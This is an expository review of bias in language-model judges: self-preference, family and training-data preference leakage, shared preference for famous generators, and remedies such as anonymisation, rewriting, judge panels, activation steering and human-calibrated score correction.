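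Huang and colleagues traced the retrievers' preference for machine-written text partly to the labels. Passages labelled as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, so a retriever could learn to treat fluent text as relevant. When the researchers drew the non-relevant examples from passages that were relevant to other queries, the preference shrank from −0.109 to −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the retrievers also became less accurate. Perplexity correlated only weakly with relevance scores across about 57.6 million query–passage pairs, with coefficients between −0.033 and −0.021. The strongest correlation accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores, although even a small effect can change the order of two otherwise equal passages.

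These results complicate the first step of the argument. BERT and MS MARCO both predate ChatGPT, so a model can learn from human-written text to favour machine-written text. The more famous generator had no advantage either. When Wang and colleagues compared rewrites by different models, five of the six retrievers favoured GPT-4's less than Llama 2's.

Training on machine-written text can still create a preference for it. Xion and Nejdl trained the retrieval model Contriever on questions with human-written passages as the correct results. In a test that included human-written and machine-written versions of each passage, it ranked the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the machine version first for 14.6%. When they instead trained it on Llama 2's versions, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. But this training explicitly rewarded Contriever for choosing Llama 2's text, whereas a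 judge trained on a web crawl that contains GPT's text only learns to predict that text.

### Fluency, quality and post-training

Fluent text is easy to predict and often better. For a model that knows the subject, a correct answer may also be easier to predict than a wrong one. So even a judge that scored only quality would tend to give higher marks to low-perplexity text.

Wataoka and colleagues used human votes as the standard, but voting errors weaken the comparison. Suppose the answer with lower perplexity is better in 80% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it 80% of the time, while voters who misjudge one pair in ten would choose it 74% of the time. The judge would seem to overvalue low perplexity even though it was right every time. Voting errors are less likely to explain the apparent bias of weak judges such as Vicuna, which probably make more mistakes than the voters.

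Post-training creates another problem because it changes which text a model predicts well. Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, so its low perplexity on a ChatGPT-like answer may come from those examples rather than from pretraining on web text. Measuring perplexity with both Vicuna and its base model, LLaMA, would help separate the two, since an answer that only Vicuna predicts well became familiar through post-training.

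Post-training could also lower a text's perplexity and raise its score without one causing the other. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, such as stating its limits before answering. Training on such answers would make them easy for GPT-4 to predict and could also lead it to rate them highly.

None of these studies compares one judge's perplexity on equally good text from several named generators. Wataoka and colleagues grouped all other models together, and Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's text with the average for unrelated models. A more direct test would give an open-weight judge answers from GPT, Claude and several less famous models, using only answers that human raters considered equally good. If familiarity favours the famous generators, the judge should have lower perplexity on their answers and score them higher,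 and this scoring advantage should mostly disappear among answers of equal perplexity. If the advantage remained, the judge would be responding to something else in the text.

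## Judges and generators related by family or training data

A text may be familiar to a judge model because the model that wrote it shares the judge's developer or training data. For example, a small model distilled from GPT picks up some of GPT's style, so a GPT judge may score the small model's answers too highly even though GPT didn't write them.

When GPT judges a student model trained on GPT's answers, the bias raises the student's scores. It helps GPT's own text only in the reverse case, where a developer trained the judge on GPT's answers and the judge came to favour GPT's style. Researchers have studied the first case in detail but have hardly studied the second.

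### When the judge wrote the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define preference leakage as an inflated score that arises because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The standard of comparison is an unrelated judge of equal ability. They describe three ways in which the judge and the data generator can be related:

- They are the same model.
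- One inherits from the other, because a developer trained it further or trained a new model on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the assistant versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. The three models that generated the training data then judged pairs of answers from the trained models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

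Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student trained on model i's answers. The leakage score for models i and j is

score = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − mᵢ) / mᵢ + (WR(j, j) − mⱼ) / mⱼ ]

where mᵢ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student i. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, so the score is 20%.

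The score is a relative deviation, so it equals the gap between the judges in percentage points only when the students are evenly matched. If the judges gave GPT-4o's student win rates of 90% and 70%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the score would be 31%, because the weaker student would average 20% and a deviation of 10 points would count as 50%.

These are the average scores over the two benchmarks:

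| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges read the same answers, so a positive score can't come only from one student being better than the other. But the score doesn't identify which judge is biased. All the high scores involve Gemini, which would happen if only Gemini favoured its own student, or if GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 had similar preferences that differed from Gemini's. The main experiment had no human ratings that could settle this.

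The smallest students had the highest scores when Li and colleagues repeated the test with LLaMA and Qwen models of several sizes. They suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often in the training answers, such as formatting.

### Weaker relationships and other training methods

The remaining tests of relatedness and training used Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. To test whether the effect is inherited, Li and colleagues had these students write the training data for new Mistral students. Although the original judges had written none of this data, the average score was 19.3% when it used the same instructions as the original data and 22.3% when it used different ones. Both are close to the 23.6% for direct training, so the effect persisted through a second round of training on model outputs.

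A family relationship had a weaker effect. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data between model generations. The older judges may also be less able to tell the answers apart, and a judge that guesses picks each student about 50% of the time, which pushes the score towards zero.

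Developers usually mix data from several sources, so the researchers replaced part of the training set with answers written by humans or by other models, keeping the total at 30,000. The score rose as they increased the share of answers from the judge's own model from 10% to 70%. They found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

The training method also mattered:

| How the student learned from the data generator | Average score |
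|---|---|
| Training on its answers | 23.6% |
| Training on its choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Seeing four of its answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

In the second method, the student wrote both answers in each pair and the data generator only chose between them. The student therefore learned the generator's preferences without imitating its text, which may explain why the score was so much lower.

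Judges could not reliably recognise their students' text. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when shown one answer and 52.0% when shown a pair. The corresponding figures were 53.2% and 44.2% for Gemini, and 41.8% and 29.8% for LLaMA. But a small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore carried clear traces of their training data, and a judge could respond to these traces without identifying the student.

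Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove their style, formatting or characteristic wording, one at a time. With Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without style, 9.8% without formatting and 11.2% without wording. The score for the LLaMA and Gemini students fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%, depending on what was removed. These drops suggest that surface features contribute to leakage, although having one model rewrite all the answers may also make them more alike in other ways. Leakage was also smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming.

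There is less evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Arena, which relies on human votes. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so preference leakage is a possible cause. But three models is a small sample, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

### When the judge learned from the generator

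The inheritance test covered only data generators that had learned from the judge. The reverse case matters more for a famous generator, because many judges may have learned from its text.

The closest experiment is in *Beyond the Surface*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 ChatGPT-generated conversations from UltraChat. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's, and the paper again measured self-preference against its gold panel.

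After training on UltraChat, Llama overrated itself by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen by 1.1. The usual assistant versions, which Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data, overrated themselves by 6.1 and 7.6 points. The paper also gives figures of 10.5 and 2.1 points for models before the UltraChat training. It labels these models as the assistant versions too, but they are probably the pretrained ones.

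Training on the same data therefore seems to have reduced self-preference. The cause is less clear, because the models acted as both writers and judges. Their answers may have become more alike, leaving each judge with less of its own style to favour, or their preferences as judges may have converged. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three members of the gold panel. If training on ChatGPT's text moved both judges' preferences closer to GPT-4o-mini's, that could make them look less biased.

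The experiment did not test whether the newly trained judges favoured ChatGPT's answers. Shared training data could reduce each judge's preference for itself while giving both judges a preference for ChatGPT, which generated the data. Researchers could check this by having the judges compare ChatGPT's answers with equally good answers from an unrelated model, before and after the UltraChat training.

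### Family preference without the judge's own text

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 on 194 prompts. A judge from each family chose between answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements.

The baseline for each family is the average support that the other three judges give to that family's text. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544, so the extra support from Qwen's own judge was 7.6 points. The corresponding figures were 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Without this baseline, Qwen's judge would seem to have a bias of 16 points, because it gave the other families' answers about 0.460. Part of that gap arises because the other judges also gave Qwen's answers relatively high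 support.

Human judgements of quality didn't explain the family effect. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and including their verdicts in the analysis left the effect almost unchanged. The judge models chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the outputs changed. The analysis counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some family preference.

Familiarity may account for much of the effect. Measured on the first 400 characters, judges' perplexity was about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on other text. Including this difference in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not mean familiarity causes 61% of the effect.

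The paper states that no judge scored its own text, but doesn't specify whether the larger or smaller model in each family wrote the answers. The larger models judged the answers in the main run. The smaller ones judged the same answers in a repeat on fewer prompts, which gave an average of 6.6 points. If either set of models wrote all the answers, one of these runs included self-preference.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, identify the model behind every answer. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They tested 12 combinations of a judge and a related generator, two of which involved the judge's own model. The other ten include these results for GPT and Claude:

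| Judge | Generator | Extra preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | +11.0 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 (June 2023) | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |

Four of the five combinations of different Llama models had an extra preference of 5.2 to 6.2 points, and the fifth had −1.3. The ten combinations average about 4.4 points.

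Mikhailov and colleagues calculated these figures as

(judge − humans) − (control judges − humans)

where each term is how often the judge, the humans or the control judges preferred the generator's answer. The controls were six models from DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft. If everyone rated the same pairs, the human figure cancels out, leaving only the difference between the related judge and the controls. Suppose humans and Claude Sonnet 4 both preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 60% of the time, while the controls preferred them 52.4% of the time. The result would be +7.6 even though Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the humans. The published figure therefore establishes a difference between judges, but not that the related judge is the one in error.

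Claude Sonnet 4's extra preference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largest for naturalness, at 11.8 points, and smallest for relevance, at 3.7, which is consistent with a preference for style. However, judges from the same family agreed hardly more than other pairs of judges, so a family preference doesn't mean that related judges generally reach the same verdicts.

Other results are mixed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that some judges rate text from their own family higher. Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect in medical answers, but their average includes the judge's own answer. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judges rated text by smaller models from their own family. Gemma gave its family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and LLaMA gave its family one 2.6 points higher, but Qwen rated its family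 2.8 points lower. Żatuchin found no same-vendor effect between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the data on products, papers and films. In the question-answering data from Tan and colleagues, he estimated a family effect almost as large as the own-model effect, but with only two families it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models from different families can also be similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for accuracy:

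similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if two such models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, they will both be right on 36% and both be wrong on 16%. They will choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both get wrong, so the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If the models being compared agree on 70% of questions, their similarity is about 0.49. The published measure uses the probabilities that the models give each option instead of only their final choices.

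Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once from a list of options and once in their own words. Nine judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked as right, with an average correlation of 0.84.

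Part of the correlation is due to ability, since strong models are more similar to strong judges. After controlling for each model's multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was higher (51% against 41%).

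Shared knowledge can explain this result even if the judge has no preference for style. If the judge and the generator have both learned the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it as correct. They may have learned it from the same web pages, or one may have learned it from the other's outputs. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. The strongest judges might therefore overlook errors they share with a leading generator, even one from a different developer.

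### How much a famous generator could gain

Family preference alone is too small to explain the largest advantages measured for a famous generator. In the study by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did. The largest family effect in *PRIMEAPE* is 11 points. Even if every judge gave GPT-4 a bonus of that size, it would account for only about a fifth of the gap. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and part of the gap may not be bias. Averaging scores across a panel also dilutes the effect. If one of five judges gives a 7.6-point bonus, the average rises by only about 1.5 points.

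However, these measurements could miss a preference that comes from widely shared training data, because the supposedly unrelated judges used for comparison may also have trained on GPT's or Claude's outputs. The *PRIMEAPE* controls include DeepSeek and Qwen models, and Anthropic has accused the developers of both of using Claude's outputs. If the controls already favour Claude's style, the 7.6 points are only the additional preference of a judge from Claude's own family.

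Preference leakage could also make a popular generator's style more common. Suppose a developer uses GPT to compare student models trained on GPT's answers with student models trained on another model's equally good answers. Inflated scores for the GPT-trained students could lead the developer to choose GPT's data, and the resulting model would spread GPT's style further. No one has measured how often this happens.

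The causes of bias within a model family are hard to separate because its models usually share an architecture, pretraining data and post-training methods. Koyama and colleagues found that Qwen-based image-captioning judges rated one another more highly than other judges did in nine of 12 cases. They suggest reused components and overlapping tuning data as possible reasons, but the models differ in too many ways to tell which matters.

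An experiment could separate the effect of post-training from that of the pretrained model. Researchers could take Llama and Qwen, train one copy of each on GPT's answers and another on Claude's, then have all four copies judge new text by GPT and Claude that human readers rated equally. If both copies trained on GPT's answers favoured GPT's text, the cause would be the post-training data. If the two Llama copies instead agreed with each other and differed from the Qwen copies, the cause would be the pretrained models. Separating the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data would be much more expensive, because researchers would have to pretrain different architectures on the same corpus.

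## Ways to reduce the bias

A remedy for one of the four effects may not reduce the others. Removing the generator's name before the judge reads a text is the easiest remedy, but it only addresses the name effect. The evaluator has to remove the name everywhere, including from sentences in which a model introduces itself and from filenames, which changed some judges' marks in Popov's tests. A program can search for model and company names, and the evaluator can then edit or drop the answers that contain them.

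*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether model names affect a judge's verdicts. The judge compares two answers with and without a well-known model's name attached, and the evaluator counts how often the verdict stays the same. Because verdicts also vary by chance, the judge repeats the comparison with nothing changed. If 95% of verdicts stay the same in the unchanged repeat but only 85% do when names are added, the names changed roughly one verdict in ten.

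Hiding names does not reduce preferences that come from the text itself. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges placed their own answers more than one rank too high even though they saw no names.

### Rewriting the answers

If judges respond to a generator's style, giving all answers the same style could reduce self-preference, family preference and shared preference. *Beyond the Surface* tested this for self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an attractive or a humorous style, and the paper compared each judge's verdicts with its gold panel, this time without DeepSeek-V3. The table shows by how many percentage points each judge overrated itself:

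| Judge | New style | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The large judges had little bias to remove. With 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 0.8 points amounts to only four questions.

Rewriting can also change what an answer says. To check for this, the paper compared numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting and found that they overlapped heavily. This suggests the answers kept their general meaning, but the check could miss small factual errors, such as a wrong date, because they would barely change the representation. A rewriter may also improve a clumsy answer more than a polished one, which would hide a real difference in quality. Evaluators who use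 rewriting should have people compare a sample of the original and rewritten answers. Rewriting also requires one extra model call per answer.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller change, replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Five judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each answer gave a choice and the reasoning for it, and the analysis kept only pairs in which exactly one choice was right. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the other, correct answer.

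To check whether the edit worked by making the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less. In a study of 500 examples, human raters also found the original and edited versions equally good. Two Llama judges improved similarly when the researchers changed the style of the judges' code without changing its test results.

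Some judges may have had no self-preference to remove. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' results on the reading task with a baseline for ordinary mistakes. Llama 4 Scout favored its own losing answers about 6 to 8 points more than the baseline, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favored theirs less than the baseline.

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer into its own style. But the judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. A model that chose the wrong option when answering is likely to choose it again when judging, whatever the wording.

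This doesn't contradict *Beyond the Surface*, where a separate model rewrote both answers in a new style. Both of Mahbub and Feng's edits to the reading answers also treat the two answers differently, so they require knowing which answer the judge wrote. A fair leaderboard would have to edit every answer the same way.

Removing markdown is a simpler edit that could reduce shared preference, since most judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured formatted text more strongly than people did. The paper recommends making the formatting uniform, but none of its nine strategies does so. Their preference was strongest for technical answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every maths answer, while Claude had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may help human readers most in technical answers, so removing them could make those answers somewhat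 worse.

### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of the five choices won the comparison. This was meant to keep one attractive feature from determining the verdict. Across four strongly biased judges, self-preference on pairs of equal quality fell by an average of 31.5%.

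Much of that improvement came from one judge, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges improved by an average of about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers, but the method takes more computing. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first, without the five choices, sometimes increased the bias slightly.

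The experiment can't show whether the five choices reduced self-preference or a preference shared by all the judges. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would also pick its own answers more often than the average answer by another model, and the measure would count this as self-preference.

Choosing a different judge may help more. Among the 20 models, the bias ranged from 0.307 for LongCat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear had a bias close to zero and also passed the test on clearly unequal answers. Such a judge could still share other judges' preference for a famous generator.

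*Judging the Judges* measured how strategies affect agreement with human verdicts, using 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The most effective strategy was to ask the model for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, run each pair in both orders, and declare a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Each comparison cost about $0.001 with Flash and $0.015 with Claude.

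Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean less favouritism, and the paper's main results don't cover how the strategies affect self-preference.

Declaring ties can also make a judge less accurate. LLMBar is a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. On this benchmark, running both orders and declaring ties lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts from 73.4% to 62.3%.

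### Steering the judge's internal activations

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference inside the judge. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for biased and unbiased verdicts by Llama-3.1-8B and calculated

steering vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

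Adding a small multiple of this vector to the activations should make the judge's verdicts less biased. An optimisation method also produced a vector that made the desired verdict more likely.

The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied the gold judgement. The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed when the judge didn't know who had written the summaries. It also includes fine-tuning on examples of preferred verdicts, which doesn't use a steering vector:

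| Method | Wrong votes for its own summary | Right votes for its own summary | Right votes for GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal remedy would reverse all the incorrect votes and none of the correct ones. A judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, which is close to the averaged vector's result. That vector therefore seems mostly to have moved votes to GPT-3.5, whether or not the change was correct. The optimised vector reversed about half of the correct votes.

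Fine-tuning corrected fewer wrong votes but kept about nine in ten of the right ones. It may do worse on new summaries, because the paper describes training on all the examples of the three kinds of vote. A prompt reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of the wrong votes.

The main results cover one small judge and one kind of text. Steering also requires access to the judge's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

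### Panels of judges

A panel can avoid self-preference by excluding each judge from decisions about its own text. Excluding related judges does the same for family preference. In the earlier example with three judges, this lowers A's average from 0.83 to 0.80 and B's from 0.63 to 0.60. The gap stays at 0.20 because both models lose the same bonus. If people like the two models' texts equally, the whole gap is shared preference, which excluding these judges doesn't remove.

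Leaving out judges makes more difference when only one competitor has a model on the panel. Suppose all three judges give an outside model, D, 0.60. A leads D by 0.23 with A's own judge included and by 0.20 without it. The remaining judges should assess both models' texts, because a lenient judge that assessed only one model's texts would give that model an unfair advantage.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families when there are no human ratings, but this advice is not a result of their experiment. Every extra judge adds at least one model call per comparison. More judges reduce random error, but they do not reduce a preference that all the judges share, such as the one for stories by reasoning models.

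### Correcting scores against people or programs

For some tasks, a program can check answers against an outside standard, which a panel lacks. It can run tests on code or compare a maths answer with the known solution. This avoids all four effects when judging whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't measure how clear the explanation is.

For other tasks, the standard usually has to come from people. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained people rate each one, and used the same nine models as judges. They then fitted this model, shown here in simplified form:

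judge's score = judge's leniency + b × human score + self bonus + family bonus + error

Here b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers by related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had small positive self bonuses, but these were comparable to the 0.02 difference between the two models' scores, so they could change which model ranked higher.

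Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated bonuses from the judge's scores. In the main part of their paper, they don't test whether the corrected scores match human ratings better on new answers. The self bonus varied by task and was usually larger for open-ended questions than for summaries, so a correction estimated on summaries may be wrong for chat replies.

The model has no term for shared preference, but evaluators could add one for each generator. Suppose people give A's and B's answers 8 points each, while unrelated judges give A 9 and B 8. The new term would be one point higher for A than for B, and subtracting it would remove the shared preference. Evaluators would need human ratings of both generators' answers to estimate these terms.

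A simpler method corrects the average result without identifying the cause. People judge a random sample of the pairs, and the evaluator calculates

corrected win rate = judges' win rate on all pairs + (human win rate on the sample − judges' win rate on the sample)

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues advise applying it separately to each criterion and to answers from the judge's own family. With a large enough sample, it removes all four effects from the average, as long as human opinion is the right standard. It costs more than the other remedies because it requires human ratings. Yang and colleagues estimate that each rating takes two to three minutes, which costs about $0.83 to $1.25 at $25 an hour.

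### Changing the training data

Some remedies would change what the judge learns in the first place. Most of them are still proposals:

| Change | What it could reduce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training different judges on the same answers | Self-preference | Tested on two models |
| Mixing answers from several generators | Preference leakage, shared preference | Tested for leakage only |
| Filtering or balancing machine-written web text | Shared preference | Proposed |
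| Recording which model wrote each training text | Unnoticed links between judges and generators | Proposed |
| Adding examples that state the model's identity | False claims to be another model | Proposed as a remedy for biased scores |

In *Beyond the Surface*, training the judges on the same ChatGPT conversations seemed to reduce their self-preference, but it may also have given them a preference for ChatGPT.

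Li and colleagues reported results on preference leakage that support mixing sources, but they didn't test whether a mixture makes the student a fairer judge. The sources may also be less varied than they appear. A mixture of answers from Claude and Kimi K3 could still teach mostly Claude's style, since Kimi K3 seems to write like Claude.

Filtering web text would remove only some of the AI text. If the main detector used by Visokay and colleagues has the error rates they estimated and works equally well on AI-edited text, removing every English-only page it flags would lower the share of such pages containing AI text from 32.8% to about 12%. Human-written articles praising GPT or Claude would also remain, so the names would keep their reputations. Balancing the text by generator is harder still, because no tool reliably identifies which model wrote a page.

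Records of where a judge's training text came from would help evaluators leave out judges that had trained on a competitor's answers, though the records alone wouldn't make a judge fairer. Developers can keep such records much more easily for text they generate themselves than for text from the web.

Training on identity examples can teach a model to give its own name instead of "Claude". If a judge model favours answers labelled "Claude" because it identifies itself as Claude, this training might remove that part of the name effect. The training wouldn't change any preference for Claude's style that the judge had learned from Claude's answers.

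### Comparing a famous model with an obscure one

Suppose a company wants to choose between a famous model, A, and an obscure one, B, to answer customers' questions. It could use this procedure:

1. Collect 1,000 real questions and have both models answer them under the same length limit. Remove model names from the answers and filenames. If a program can check some answers for correctness, report those results separately.
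2. Choose three judges from developers other than A's and B's, and leave out any judge known to have trained on either model's answers. Keep only judges that pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 clearly unequal pairs, as Yang and colleagues did.
3. Have each judge compare every pair in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, count half a win for each model. At the prices in *Judging the Judges*, the 3,000 comparisons would cost about $3 to $45, including both orders.
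4. Choose 200 pairs at random and have three people judge each one, without names but with the formatting that customers would see. At the rate that Yang and colleagues estimate, the 600 ratings would cost $500 to $750. Reading two answers at once may take longer and cost more.
5. Use the human verdicts to correct the judges' win rate.

Suppose the judges prefer A in 68% of all pairs. On the 200 pairs that people also judged, the judges prefer A in 67% and people prefer it in 53%. The result is

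corrected win rate = 68% + (53% − 67%) = 54%

If the judges and people agree on 80% of the sampled pairs, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 48% to 60%, so the company can't be confident that its customers would prefer A. The judges' uncorrected interval, about 65% to 71%, would make A look clearly better.

In this example, the judges save little human work. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 53%, with a margin of about 7 points instead of 6. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 520 pairs judged by people. Judges that agreed with people more often would save more.

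The 14-point gap between the judges and people is too large to be chance. The judges saw no names and had no known link to A, so shared preference is the most likely cause. An expert should still check some of the disagreements, because the human raters may have missed factual errors.

The company can look for the cause with extra tests that don't count toward the final score. If removing markdown from both models' answers lowers the judges' preference for A from 68% to 60%, formatting probably explains about eight points of it. The company can measure the effect of names by showing the judges the same answers under true, swapped and invented names. It can also have A and B judge the pairs. If A chooses its own answers 75% of the time, seven points more than the unrelated judges do, that suggests self-preference.

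The company should collect new human verdicts whenever A, B or one of the judges changes, because a correction based on old answers may not fit new ones.
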